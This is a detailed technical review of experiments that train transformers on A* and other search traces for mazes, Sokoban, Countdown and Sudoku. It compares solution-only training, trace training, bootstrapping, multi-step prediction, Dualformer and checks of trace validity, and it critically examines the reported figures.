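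Training on more mazes helped the solution-only network, so its difficulty on 30×30 mazes cannot have come only from having too few layers to find the route. At least part of the difficulty must have been in learning a method for finding it.

### Sokoban

Lehnert and colleagues then repeated the comparison on 7×7 Sokoban puzzles with two boxes, using 100,000 training puzzles and non-deterministic A∗. Some token sequences reached almost 100,000 tokens, too long to fit in their processors' memory, so they left out every puzzle whose sequence exceeded 10,000 tokens. They tested on puzzles with sequences of similar length, so their percentages apply only to puzzles that A∗ can solve fairly quickly.

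The test set contained 200 puzzles, and the figures are averages over three training runs. "Solved" means that at least one of the 64 plans was legal and got both boxes onto docks. The ± values are standard errors, which estimate how much the averages would vary between sets of runs.

| Parameters | Model | Solved | Solved optimally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million | solution-only | 90.3% ± 1.0 | 86.8% ± 0.3 |
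| 45 million | correct-trace | 92.5% ± 1.0 | 90.8% ± 1.6 |
| 175 million | solution-only | 95.7% ± 0.2 | 90.0% ± 0.8 |
| 175 million | correct-trace | 95.2% ± 0.9 | 93.2% ± 1.0 |
| about 750 million | solution-only | 96.5% ± 0.1 | 92.2% ± 1.2 |

Traces help much less in Sokoban than in large mazes. At 45 million parameters, they raised the share of puzzles solved optimally by 4.0 percentage points, or eight puzzles out of 200. At 175 million, the gain was 3.2 points, about six puzzles. At that size, the solution-only model was just as good as the correct-trace model at finding some solution, so the traces helped only with finding the shortest one. Lehnert and colleagues point out that the 175-million-parameter correct-trace model slightly outperformed a solution-only model four times its size. It led by only one point on optimal solutions, and the larger model solved more puzzles overall.

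A retest by Su and colleagues, on 1,000 puzzles with models of about 46 million parameters, makes the advantage look less secure. When they required at least one optimal plan in 64 attempts, the correct-trace model led 92.9% to 86.8%. When they required three optimal plans, its lead shrank to one point, 84.4% to 83.4%. When they required three legal plans of any length, the solution-only model led 90.0% to 89.0%. Most of the advantage in Sokoban thus came from puzzles on which the correct-trace model found a shortest plan only once or twice in 64 attempts.

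Lehnert and colleagues chose Sokoban as the more complex task, and it is more complex for A∗, whose traces are longer there than on any of their other problems. But their solution-only model did far better on Sokoban than the comparable model did on 30×30 mazes, where Su and colleagues measured 30.0%. One likely reason is that the Sokoban plans are among the shortest in the study. How much A∗ has to search is evidently a poor predictor of how much a transformer gains from training on search traces.

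### Search dynamics bootstrapping

The name Searchformer belongs to models that Lehnert and colleagues trained further, by a method they call search dynamics bootstrapping. They started with the 45-million correct-trace model for Sokoban and tried to make its traces shorter without making its plans worse. One round of the method works as follows:

1. The model writes 32 different responses to each training puzzle.
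2. A program discards the responses that do not end in an optimal plan and picks the shortest of the rest, counted in tokens.
3. If this response is shorter than the original A∗ example for the puzzle, it takes that example's place in the training data. Otherwise the original stays.
4. The model trains for another 10,000 steps on the new data.

Lehnert and colleagues did this three times, each time sampling from the latest model. A round takes 3.2 million responses, according to Su and colleagues.

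Non-deterministic A∗ can take more or fewer steps on the same puzzle, depending on how it breaks ties. A model that has learned to imitate many such runs will also produce traces of varying length, so there are shorter ones to find. Like outcome-based reinforcement learning, the procedure ignores the content of the traces, but it also selects the shorter ones.

The table compares the length of A∗ traces with that of the model's traces on puzzles the model solved optimally. A ratio above 1 means the model's traces were shorter.

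| Model | Solved | Solved optimally | Length of A∗ trace ÷ length of model's trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct-trace | 92.5% | 90.8% | 0.919 |
| Searchformer, round 1 | 95.5% | 93.5% | 1.062 |
| Searchformer, round 2 | 96.0% | 93.4% | 1.181 |
| Searchformer, round 3 | 95.5% | 93.7% | 1.343 |

After the third round, traces that ended in an optimal plan averaged 3,094 tokens, compared with 4,222 for A∗. Lehnert and colleagues report a reduction of 26.8%, which differs from the reduction implied by those averages because it is based on the average of the ratios for individual puzzles. The ratio may also favour the model because the paper defines it using the model's shortest trace for each puzzle, although the results table describes an average.

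The plans improved only in the first round. After that, the traces kept getting shorter while accuracy stayed the same. In an earlier version of the paper, submitted to ICLR in 2024, Lehnert and colleagues reported 93.5% of puzzles solved and up to 12.7% fewer search steps. In the later version, the reduction was twice as large, with almost no change in accuracy. The total gain in optimal solutions, from 90.8% to 93.7%, is about six puzzles, and each figure has a standard error of 1.6 points.

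In the larger test by Su and colleagues, three rounds of bootstrapping raised the correct-trace model's score under the one-in-64 rule only slightly, from 92.9% to between 94.4% and 94.9%. The share of puzzles with at least three optimal plans rose more, from 84.4% to 91.2% after one round, and then changed little. Bootstrapping made the model more consistent on puzzles it had previously solved only occasionally, as one might expect from training it on its own best responses.

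Su and colleagues also found much less shortening. They averaged over all 64 responses, whether or not the plan was optimal. The average was 3,600 tokens for the correct-trace model, rose to 3,785 after the first round, and was 3,283 after the third, an overall reduction of 9%. Part of the difference probably comes from unsuccessful responses. Lehnert and colleagues report that when their models ended with a legal but unnecessarily long plan, the traces were longer than those of A∗, even after bootstrapping.

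### Whether shorter traces mean a more efficient search

Lehnert and colleagues concluded that Searchformer no longer imitated A∗ and had "discovered a new way of solving a planning problem using fewer search steps". Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Position*, which argues against describing intermediate tokens as reasoning or thinking. They summarise the claim as the transformer becoming "more optimal" than A∗, and call it questionable if taken literally, because A∗ is provably optimal.

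Lehnert and colleagues claimed only that Searchformer finds plans as short as A∗'s with less searching, not that it finds better ones, so this point about plans does not count against their claim. However, a standard argument limits how much searching any algorithm can save.

Suppose an algorithm must guarantee a shortest plan and has no information beyond the heuristic. If it is about to return a plan of length *C* while some state *n* on its open list has *f*(*n*) < *C*, it has to explore *n* first, because the goal could be only *h*(*n*) moves from *n*, which would make a plan through *n* shorter. It therefore has to explore every state whose *f* is below the length of the shortest plan. Beyond these states, A∗ explores only some of those whose *f* equals that length, so another algorithm with the same guarantee and information could explore fewer states than A∗ only by skipping more of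 the states where *f* is equal.

Searchformer is not bound by this limit, because it does not guarantee finding the shortest plan. It could have learned which tied nodes to explore first. It could also have learned something that the heuristic lacks. The Sokoban heuristic does not account for boxes stuck in corners, and a network trained on 100,000 solved puzzles might recognise an unsolvable position and leave it unexplored. If so, Searchformer would be searching more efficiently than A∗ with this heuristic, though it would sometimes miss the shortest plan.

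But a trace can also become shorter because the model leaves out part of the record. In the trace of the nine-cell maze, the line "create 1 1 c2 c1" has no effect on the plan, since the search ends before A∗ explores (1,1). A response without that line would be five tokens shorter and end in the same optimal plan, so the bootstrapping procedure would select it over the genuine A∗ trace. But A∗ has to create (1,1) when it explores (0,1), because the search might still need it, so the shorter response would be an incomplete account of the same search. The procedure would also accept a trace that closed a state it had never created, or one with false costs, as long as the final plan was optimal.

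Lehnert and colleagues measured search steps by counting tokens and scored the Sokoban plans without considering the traces. Their results therefore don't show whether Searchformer searched better or left steps out of its traces. Su and colleagues describe these traces as sketches of the search process, which suggests that the model omitted steps, but they don't report how many steps were missing or illegal.

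A program could settle much of this by replaying the shortened traces. For every state that a trace closes, the program would check that the trace creates all the new states one move away, with the right costs. The validator that Valmeekam and colleagues wrote for mazes would not be enough, because the errors they list do not include failing to create a neighbour. If the traces passed this fuller check and still explored fewer states than A∗, that would be good evidence of a more efficient search. Comparing them with the shortest of 32 real A∗ runs on each puzzle would show how much of the saving A∗ could achieve through lucky tie-breaking.

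Lehnert and colleagues say their results are far from competitive with planning programs, and they did not present their models as a practical replacement. Traces can grow exponentially with the length of the plan, and the 175-million-parameter model for Sokoban already needed 64 GPUs to train. Partly because of these computing demands, Su and colleagues went on to study how much of a trace a model needs. Valmeekam and colleagues objected that such work had not analysed whether the models' traces were correct, and they later checked this in their own maze models.

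## Other search traces, shortened traces and training with no trace

Lehnert and colleagues compared models that had search traces in both training and testing with models that had them in neither. Their results therefore do not show whether the traces helped during training, at test time or both. They also do not show whether the solution-only models failed because they lacked search or because next-token prediction on plans alone is a poor way to learn. Experiments with other puzzles, shortened traces and a different training objective separate some of these causes.

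### Countdown and Stream of Search

In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. With four numbers, the player can choose any of six pairs and four operations, so there are 24 possible first steps. Three numbers then remain, which gives 12 possible second steps, and the last two numbers give four possible final steps. There are therefore 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 possible sequences of steps.

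In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on written searches for solutions, including the dead ends. Some were depth-first searches, which follow one line of operations to its end and, if it fails, return to the last state with an untried option. The table shows a depth-first search for a way to make 16 from 96, 11, 78 and 22. The example comes from *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* by Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), who used the same format.

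| Operation | Numbers left | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 96 − 78 = 18 | 11, 22, 18 | continue |
| 22 − 11 = 11 | 18, 11 | continue |
| 18 − 11 = 7 | 7 | dead end, back to 18, 11 |
| 18 + 11 = 29 | 29 | dead end, back to 11, 22, 18 |
| 18 − 11 = 7 | 22, 7 | continue |
| 22 − 7 = 15 | 15 | dead end, back to 22, 7 |
| 22 + 7 = 29 | 29 | dead end, back to 11, 22, 18 |
| 22 ÷ 11 = 2 | 18, 2 | continue |
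| 18 − 2 = 16 | 16 | target reached |

In the training text, a dead end is a line such as "7,16 unequal: No Solution", and the next line returns to an earlier state. The corresponding example for a solution-only model contains only the three operations that lead to 16.

Other searches were breadth-first, meaning the program tries several first steps before it follows any of them further. In one example, the target is 18 and the numbers are 74, 24, 36 and 44. The program keeps five first steps and then five second steps from each, so it writes down 30 intermediate states before it tries a last step. It then finds the solution 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18, which uses only two of the 30 states.

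Gandhi and colleagues generated 500,000 searches with 12 versions of these two methods. The programs estimated how promising each state was, for example from the gap between the target and the sum of the remaining numbers, and discarded unpromising ones. This sometimes eliminated the solution, and only 57% of the searches reached the target. The search traces omit these estimates, whereas an A∗ trace includes the costs that determine the order of the search.

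A model with 250 million parameters trained on these searches solved 51.27% of problems with new sets of numbers, even though 43% of its training examples ended in failure. A model of the same size trained on 500,000 correct solutions solved only 25.73%.

However, the model that writes out a search had more chances to succeed. Gandhi and colleagues counted a problem as solved if a correct solution appeared anywhere in the response. The search model could try many combinations and stop when one worked, while the solution-only model gave only one.

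Gandhi and colleagues then trained the search model further on its own output. In one method, called STaR, they sampled responses, kept 100,000 that reached the target, trained on those and repeated the process. After three rounds, accuracy had risen by about 5 percentage points. A form of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct and short responses added about 6 points. Both methods also reduced arithmetic errors, which had averaged about two per response.

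The improved models solved about 36% of a sample of training problems on which the original search had failed. Each problem's training example came from only one of the 12 programs, and another program might have solved it, so this result is not strong evidence of new search methods on its own. The models also solved about 4% of the problems that none of the 12 programs could solve. Checking all 1,152 sequences would solve any of these problems, so they were difficult only for programs that discard states. But copying the 12 programs perfectly would not have solved them, so the models must have departed from the searches they learned from.

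*Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) describes a follow-up that edits the model's own failed searches. Where a search misses the next step of a known solution, a program inserts that step, deletes the rest of the search and lets the model continue from there. The edited text is useful for training even though no search algorithm produced it.

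### Backtracking compared with repeated guessing

If the search model's advantage comes from having more attempts, a solution-only model should catch up when it gets more attempts. Qin and colleagues tested this by giving both kinds of model the same computation. The backtracking model wrote one long depth-first search, while the solution-only model wrote many independent answers, which a program checked. The models had 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku, and each game had 200 test problems.

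The same amount of computation can produce different numbers of tokens. Each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the response's length. By Qin and colleagues' formula, one 4,096-token search in Countdown takes about as much computation as 11 answers of 512 tokens, the maximum length for the solution-only model.

In Countdown, the solution-only model did better than the backtracking model at every budget, probably because the backtracking model had learned the weaknesses of the search it copied. It tended to solve the same problems as the depth-first program, after a similar number of dead ends. With its full 4,096 tokens it solved 102 of the 200 problems (51%), while the program had solved 57% of the problems used to make the training data. Making the backtracking model larger did not help, but the solution-only model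 improved with size. The solution-only model also needed no more than ten attempts for most of the problems it could solve.

Shortening the traces did help. Qin and colleagues removed one intermediate step from the written searches, so the model had to work it out internally. The model trained on these shorter traces solved 124 problems, roughly matching the solution-only model. Qin and colleagues say that it solved everything the model trained on full traces did and more, but their table lists 19 problems that only the full-trace model solved.

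In Sudoku, the backtracking model did better at every budget. The puzzles started with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled. The search program filled in the cells it could determine with seven standard techniques, guessed when it was stuck, and wrote "REVERT" when it undid a guess.

Qin and colleagues attribute the difference to search depth. A Countdown solution has three steps, so starting again discards little work, whereas a Sudoku solution has 50 to 60, so starting again discards a lot of correct work. To test this, they made the search deeper by joining two Countdown problems. The solution-only model's lead shrank, and at some budgets disappeared. Filling in ten more cells of each Sudoku narrowed the backtracking model's lead at 38 million parameters, but the results at 17 million were unclear.

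The quality of the traces may also matter. The Sudoku program solved about 98% of its puzzles, so a model that copied it had far more room to improve than one that copied the Countdown program. Changing a game's depth can also change how often the search program succeeds, so these tests do not fully separate the two explanations.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning changed the result in Countdown. It raised the backtracking model's accuracy to nearly 70% at 4,096 tokens, well above that of the program it had first copied. The solution-only model's first-attempt accuracy rose to just over 40%, but its answers became so similar that further attempts added little. A model that has learned to write searches may therefore gain more from later training, even if it starts out behind.

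The comparison also depends on having a program that can recognise a correct answer. Answers are easy to check in both games. When Qin and colleagues instead took the solution-only model's most frequent answer in Countdown, the model did about as well as it did with a single attempt.

### Why next-token training on bare solutions can fail

More attempts cannot help a model that has learned nothing about which way to go. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, describe how a model can fail to learn this even when the problem has a very simple solution. Several separate arms lead outwards from the start, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The model sees all the links in random order, along with the start and the goal, and has to write the path.

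Suppose the links are 7→3, 3→9, 7→5 and 5→2, the start is 7 and the goal is 2. The answer is 7, 5, 2. The easy way to find it is to work backwards, because only 5 leads to 2 and only 7 leads to 5. A network that did this internally could then write the path in forward order.

During training, however, the network always receives the correct earlier tokens. When it has to predict the 2, the 5 is already in its input, so it only needs to find the link that begins with 5. The same shortcut works for every point after the first move. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer.

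The shortcut doesn't work for the first move, because several links begin at the start. That move is also the only remaining token from which the network could learn to plan. To predict it on a long arm, the network has to work back through several links, and getting all but one of these steps right gives no better prediction than getting none right. Training therefore gives little indication of which partial method to improve. With ten possible operations for each of five steps, the network would in effect have to find one combination among 100,000. Bachmann and Nagarajan state an exponential lower bound of this kind, but they argue for it only informally. The bound also depends on assumptions that exclude some parallel methods and helpful earlier training.

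In their experiments, the models fitted 200,000 training examples perfectly but chose the correct arm on new examples about as often as chance, which is one time in five when there are five arms. When the researchers supplied the first step of a randomly chosen arm, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, as they would if they had learned the shortcut. The same thing happened with GPT-2 Large, an older pretrained language model, and with Mamba, which is not a transformer. *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (2025) also reports that modern next-token predictors struggle with the task.

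Two changes to the training support this explanation. When the models had to write the path backwards from the goal, they learned the task, because each token then required only a simple lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan also replaced the earlier answer tokens in the input with a meaningless symbol, which removed the shortcut. Most models could not learn under this harder condition, but on some of the easier graphs, models learned to solve new examples.

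A search trace can break up the difficult first prediction in a similar way. Each line of an A∗ trace follows from the maze and the lines before it, so the network gets a separate training signal for each small step. This benefit requires only intermediate tokens that are easier to predict than the answer and that make the answer easier to predict, so the trace need not come from A∗ or even from an efficient search.

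Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. Mazes are also less extreme than their graphs, since a maze can have many junctions and several correct routes. But if their explanation applies to mazes at all, a different training objective should improve a solution-only model without any search traces.

### Training on mazes without traces

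Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, tried such an objective. For each training example, they drew a fraction μ at random between 0 and 1, hid that fraction of the tokens, and trained the network to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones. The penalty is

−log *P*(hidden tokens | visible tokens),

averaged over the random choices. The network may have to predict the first half of a path from the second half, or nearly the whole path from the maze alone. It cannot rely on seeing the previous step. At test time, it writes the path one token at a time from start to goal, like any other model.

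The table shows accuracy on the mazes of Lehnert and colleagues for models trained on 100,000 mazes. Nolte and colleagues took all the figures for next-token training from the earlier paper.

| Training | Parameters | 10×10 | 20×20 | 30×30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| multi-step prediction, no traces | 8 million | 98.5% | 95.2% | 85.5% |
| next-token prediction, no traces | 15 million | 93.6% | 39.0% | 13.3% |
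| next-token prediction, no traces | 175 million | 94.9% | 53.5% | 19.3% |
| next-token prediction, A∗ traces | 175 million | 98.5% | 90.4% | 70.2% |

The scoring favors the small multi-step model, trained without traces, which appears to beat a correct-trace model more than 20 times its size. Under the exact-match rule used for these figures, the correct-trace model got no credit for a correct plan if its trace contained any error, while the multi-step model had to match only the path.

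Besides the objective, Nolte and colleagues also changed the length of training and the shape of the network. They trained for up to 3,000 passes through the data, compared with 64 in the original study. Their network was narrow but deep, with 20 layers each in the encoder and decoder, while the 15-million-parameter model had six in each. The extra layers could matter a great deal if the network has to find the route before it writes anything.

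A second experiment gives a better comparison. Nolte and colleagues generated mazes in which only one route connects any two cells, so that the scoring rule could not penalise an equally good path. They trained both kinds of model themselves, each with 8 million parameters, on the same number of mazes. They also tuned the settings for next-token training and used the architecture that worked better for next-token training. Multi-step prediction solved every 20×20 test maze and 93.8% of the 30×30 mazes, while next-token prediction solved 20.6% and 18.8%.

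The next-token model fitted its 10×10 training mazes sooner but solved only about half of the new ones, so it generalised poorly. Multi-step training was sensitive to numerical precision. When the multi-step model used 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers for token positions, its accuracy on 30×30 mazes was 40%, still about twice that of next-token prediction.

In these mazes, a wrong turn at a junction leads to the goal only if you go back. To write the correct path, a model must therefore work out which branch contains the goal before it writes each turn. The multi-step model did this on nearly all the 30×30 mazes without writing a trace. By the rough calculation given earlier, ten rounds of doubling would cover every route in a 900-cell maze, and a network with 40 layers in total might fit that many. Nobody has shown that the model uses such a method, but transformers can evidently learn to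 plan routes of this size within their layers.

A network may also revise an answer without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a model that takes several internal steps before it answers a multiple-choice question. In 32% of cases, the model's preferred answer held steady for at least three steps, then changed to another that also held steady. Accuracy was 34% higher in these cases, but the changes may not be the cause, since they may occur on different kinds of question. Switching between listed answers is also much simpler than searching a maze.

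### Dualformer and incomplete traces

Su and colleagues kept next-token prediction but removed parts of the A∗ traces during training. Their model, Dualformer, learned from a random mixture of complete traces and four shortened versions. The table shows each version of the three-by-three maze's trace, which has nine lines and 45 tokens when complete.

| Level | What it removes | What remains of the trace |
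|---|---|---|
| 1 | all "close" lines | five "create" lines with their costs, 25 tokens |
| 2 | the cost tokens as well | create 0 2, create 0 1, create 0 0, create 1 1, create 1 0 |
| 3 | also 30% of the "create" lines, at random | for example, create 0 2, create 0 0, create 1 1, create 1 0 |
| 4 | the whole trace | nothing |

None of these shortened traces is a legal run of A∗. Without "close" lines, the trace does not show which cell the algorithm explored from, and it never closes the goal. Without costs, a reader cannot check that the search took the cell with the lowest *f*. At level 3, the trace can jump from the start to (0,0), which is two moves away. But the remaining lines are still true of the maze, since every cell they name is free and reachable, whereas many lines in swapped traces are false for the given maze.

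In training on mazes, 45% of the examples given to Dualformer had complete traces, 50% had one of the partly shortened versions, and 5% had no trace. The user can choose whether the trained model writes a trace by supplying the first word of its response. The word "create" starts a trace, and "plan" starts the path immediately. The next table gives results on 30×30 mazes, scored as before. The three models trained with only some levels of removal were given complete traces half the time.

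| Model | At least 1 / at least 3 of 64 plans optimal | Average length of trace, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| solution-only | 30.0% / 26.0% | none |
| Dualformer, no trace written | 80.0% / 66.0% | none |
| correct-trace | 93.3% / 82.4% | 1,538 |
| trained with level 1 | 97.5% / 93.3% | 1,183 |
| trained with levels 1 and 2 | 98.1% / 93.4% | 966 |
| trained with levels 1 to 3 | 96.8% / 92.2% | 759 |
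| Dualformer, trace written | 97.6% / 93.2% | 854 |

Removing parts of the traces improved the plans. Leaving the "close" lines out of some examples produced the whole improvement, and further removals mainly shortened the traces. Dualformer's traces were 44% shorter than the correct-trace model's, but this is not evidence that it searched more efficiently. Half of its training examples had partly shortened traces, so a model that copied the mixture would write less on average without exploring fewer cells.

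Results on Sokoban puzzles were similar. When Dualformer wrote out a trace, it found an optimal plan in at least one of 64 attempts on 94.5% of puzzles, compared with 92.9% for the correct-trace model. Its traces averaged 1,482 tokens, compared with 3,600 for the correct-trace model. Su and colleagues also removed steps at random from worked solutions to mathematics problems before fine-tuning two language models on them. Removing a tenth of the steps raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B from 16.9% to 18.6% and that of Llama 3 8B from 19.7% to 20.1%.

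Su and colleagues trained a version of Dualformer on 20×20 mazes with walls in 30% to 50% of the cells, and it solved every test maze in that range. But when walls filled only 10% or 20% of the cells, it solved none of the 50 test mazes at either density, even with 64 attempts at each maze. Su and colleagues suspect that the problem descriptions had become too short for the model, since fewer walls mean fewer tokens. Whatever the reason, the model had not learned a search procedure that works on any maze, whereas A∗ would find a shortest path through all of these.

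### How much of the benefit comes from training

Dualformer's plans without a trace are the most informative result, because they distinguish the benefit of learning from traces from the benefit of writing them. When Dualformer wrote no trace, it could not use one as working memory or get extra positions from it. It still found an optimal plan on 80.0% of the 30×30 mazes, compared with 30.0% for the solution-only model, although only one in twenty of its training examples omitted the trace. When it wrote a trace, the figure rose to 97.6%.

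By this measure, training accounts for 50 of the 67.6 points between the solution-only model and Dualformer with a trace, or about three quarters. Under the stricter rule, which requires three optimal plans, it accounts for 40 of 67.2 points, or about 60%. The shares differ partly because Dualformer's plans vary more. Without generating a trace, it found an average of 18 different correct plans per maze in 64 attempts, while the solution-only model found fewer than two, so Dualformer had more distinct chances to pass under the lenient rule.

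The accuracy of a single response would be a better basis for this division. Su and colleagues report an average score over individual responses, counting a wrong plan as zero, and give 0.906 for Dualformer without a trace. But they also report that only 85.7% of the mazes had three or more correct plans among the 64 responses, which would limit the average to about 0.86. At least one of the figures is therefore wrong or does not follow the stated definition.

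In Sokoban, writing the trace made no clear difference. The paper reports that, without a trace, 97.3% of puzzles were solved optimally but only 94.8% were solved at all. This is impossible, so the two columns are probably swapped. Even the lower figure is as good as Dualformer's 94.5% with a trace.

Training on traces may help because predicting them discourages the network from memorising plans or relying on the shortcut that Bachmann and Nagarajan describe, rather than because the network learns to search. Multi-step prediction produces a comparable improvement without search traces. Most of the solution-only models' weakness in mazes therefore seems to come from next-token training on plans alone, and traces are one of several ways to correct it.

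A∗'s search record, with its costs and closed list, adds little that these experiments can detect, since models did better when part of it was missing. Writing a trace at test time raised the score by 17.6 points, which could come from the cells the trace names or from the extra token positions. Su and colleagues' results cannot distinguish between the two, because all the shortened traces named real cells of the right maze.

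The best evidence that written search itself helps comes from Sudoku, where a model that wrote out its guesses and took them back did better than one that spent the same computation on fresh attempts. But the comparison model learned by next-token prediction on solutions alone, the kind of training that did badly in mazes. Qin and colleagues did not test a Sudoku model trained by multi-step prediction. Such a model might need less written backtracking, or none.

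## Checking whether models trained on correct traces write correct traces

Most of the experiments so far scored a model's plans and ignored its traces. Lehnert and colleagues' exact-match rule covered the trace too, but a model failed if it broke a tie differently from A∗, even if every step was legal. Valmeekam and colleagues, at Arizona State University, wrote a program that checks whether each step is legal for the given maze. If a model trained on correct traces plans by running the search it writes down, its correct plans should come after valid traces, and a mistake in the trace should often make the plan wrong.

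### The models and the mazes

These models use the Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture with a smaller vocabulary, which reduces it from about 500 million parameters to about 380 million. They have only a decoder, which handles the problem and the response as one sequence, whereas Lehnert and colleagues' models have a separate encoder for the problem. They were trained on 500,000 mazes of 30×30 cells, each with its A∗ trace and shortest path. *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025), a companion study from the same group, describes what appears to be the same model, trained for 255,000 steps on eight examples at a time, or about four passes through the data.

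Five generators supplied the test mazes, 1,000 from each.

| Generator | How it builds a maze | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson's algorithm | walks at random from an unvisited cell until it meets the existing maze, and erases any loop the walk makes | no loops, and every loop-free maze is equally likely |
| Kruskal's algorithm | removes walls at random between regions that are not yet connected | no loops, many short branches and dead ends |
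| Depth-first search | carves a path until it gets stuck, then backs up to find a new direction | no loops, few junctions, long corridors |
| Drunkard's walk | starts with solid wall and clears every cell that a random walk visits | loops and open chambers |
| Searchformer style | turns a random 30% to 50% of cells into walls and discards mazes that are unsolvable or too easy | loops and scattered obstacles |

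Valmeekam and colleagues trained one model on Wilson mazes and another on Searchformer-style mazes. They tested both on five kinds of maze, and each model had seen only one of them in training. Three of the five kinds have no loops, so only one route connects any two cells, while the other two kinds may have several.

### Replaying a trace with one line missing

To see how the validator treats a mistake, suppose a model solves the nine-cell maze from the first section but leaves out the line "create 0 0 c2 c1". Its plan, (0,2), (0,1), (0,0), (1,0), is still a shortest path.

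| Line of the trace | Open list before the line | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| create 0 2 c0 c3 | empty | legal |
| close 0 2 c0 c3 | (0,2) | legal |
| create 0 1 c1 c2 | empty | legal, since (0,1) is free and borders (0,2) |
| close 0 1 c1 c2 | (0,1) | legal |
| create 1 1 c2 c1 | empty | legal, since (1,1) is free and borders (0,1) |
| close 0 0 c2 c1 | (1,1) | error: (0,0) is not on the open list |
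| create 1 0 c3 c0 | (1,1) | further error: (1,0) does not border (0,1), the last cell legally closed |
| close 1 0 c3 c0 | (1,1) | further error: (1,0) is not on the open list |

The goal would then never get onto the closed list, which is a fourth error. One wrong operation in A∗ can make many later ones illegal, so counting every error would exaggerate how much the model got wrong. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore report only the first error in each trace. Partial credit is also hard to define, because after an illegal step the lists no longer correspond to any state that A∗ could be in.

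The verdict on this trace is nevertheless harsh, because the trace still contains everything needed to find the route. The line "close 0 0 c2 c1" gives the same coordinates and costs as the missing line.

The validator is lenient in other respects, so a trace can pass the checks in the paper's final version without being a run of A∗. An earlier version listed a rule against closing a cell while another open cell had a lower *f*. The final version's list of errors omits that rule and adds a check that the plan matches the trace. Neither list includes a wrong cost as an error in itself.

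### How often correct plans follow valid traces

On new Wilson mazes, the model trained on Wilson mazes gave a correct plan 79.9% of the time. Of those 799 plans, 97.7% followed a valid trace and about 18 did not. The model trained on Searchformer-style mazes did worse on its own kind of maze, giving a correct plan 56.2% of the time. Of those plans, 81.1% followed a valid trace and about 106 did not.

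The next table shows how validity varies by maze type. The figures for Wilson training come from the earlier version of the paper, in which the model learned from only 50,000 mazes.

| Test mazes | Trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes: plan accuracy / correct plans with a valid trace | Trained on 500,000 Searchformer-style mazes: plan accuracy / correct plans with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 50.1% / 95.2% | 40.8% / 89.0% |
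| Kruskal | 49.7% / 96.2% | 44.6% / 93.0% |
| Depth-first search | 30.8% / 82.1% | 19.9% / 85.4% |
| Drunkard's walk | 2.5% / 4.0% | 62.1% / 85.2% |
| Searchformer style | 0% / none | 56.2% / 81.1% |

The Wilson-trained model did as well on Kruskal mazes as on Wilson mazes, but it almost always failed on mazes with loops. It solved 25 of the 1,000 drunkard's-walk mazes, and one of those 25 plans followed a valid trace. On these mazes, a reader who took the trace as an account of how the model found a correct plan would nearly always be wrong, though there were few correct plans.

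The Searchformer-trained model had the lowest share of valid traces on the kind of maze it was trained on, so unfamiliar mazes do not always make traces less reliable. This may be because a maze with loops, unlike a loop-free maze, often has several correct routes, so a model can make a mistake in its trace and still reach one of them.

Some of these figures vary a lot between training runs. In the earlier version of the paper, a model trained on 500,000 Wilson mazes for 200,000 steps reached 31.9% plan accuracy on Wilson mazes, and 79.0% of its correct plans had valid traces. The later model, trained on the same number of mazes for 55,000 more steps, scored 79.9% and 97.7%. The extra steps alone seem unlikely to explain such a large difference.

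Valmeekam and colleagues also retrained the Searchformer-style model from different starting weights. Its plan accuracy on Searchformer-style mazes rose to 64.9%. The table lists its trace validity on these mazes as 58.9%, which seems to be a share of all mazes rather than of correct plans, because the retrained model's validity figure is slightly below its plan accuracy on all five test sets. If so, about 91% of its correct plans on Searchformer-style mazes had valid traces, up from 81.1% for the original model.

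### Where the traces go wrong

The table below lists the first error the validator found in each response, with an example of how it could arise in the nine-cell maze. The percentages seem to pool all five test sets, because on Wilson mazes alone about 78% of the Wilson-trained model's responses had both a correct plan and a valid trace.

| First error | Example in the nine-cell maze | Trained on Wilson mazes | Trained on Searchformer-style mazes |
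|---|---|---|---|
| unreadable line | "create 0 0 c2", with one cost missing | 35.76% | 31.12% |
| closes a cell that is not on the open list | "close 0 0" with no earlier "create 0 0" | 10.24% | 18.00% |
| plan differs from the trace | all nine lines, then the plan through (1,1) | 8.24% | 6.72% |
| creates a wall cell | "create 1 2" after "close 0 2" | 2.98% | 3.34% |
| never closes the goal | the trace stops after "create 1 0" | 0.14% | 0.78% |
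| closes a cell twice | "close 0 1" appears twice | 0.04% | 0.24% |
| creates a cell that does not border the last closed one | "create 2 1" after "close 0 1" | 0.00% | 0.08% |
| no error | | 42.60% | 39.72% |

More than half of the invalid responses contain a line that the program cannot parse, so they arguably fail to describe a search at all. The program checks for such lines first, so these traces may also contain illegal steps. In the traces that the program could parse, the models almost never created a cell in the wrong place. They more often closed a cell that they had not put on the open list. Avoiding this mistake requires keeping track of lines written much earlier.

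The cases most relevant to whether the model uses its trace are those in which it wrote a legal search that reached the goal and then gave a different plan. This happened in about 16% of the Wilson-trained model's responses with otherwise legal traces (8.24 out of 50.84) and about 14% of the other model's. Valmeekam and colleagues call this a lack of faithfulness between the trace and the answer.

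It does show that the models did not reliably take their plans from their traces. But an A∗ trace does not state the plan directly. Its parent links lead backwards from the goal, whereas the model has to write the plan forwards from the start. To choose the right branch at the first junction, the model must already have followed those links back from the goal internally. Bachmann and Nagarajan found the same difficulty in next-token training on solutions without traces. Some mismatches may therefore come from models that used the trace but failed to follow the links back correctly, the one step that the trace leaves out.

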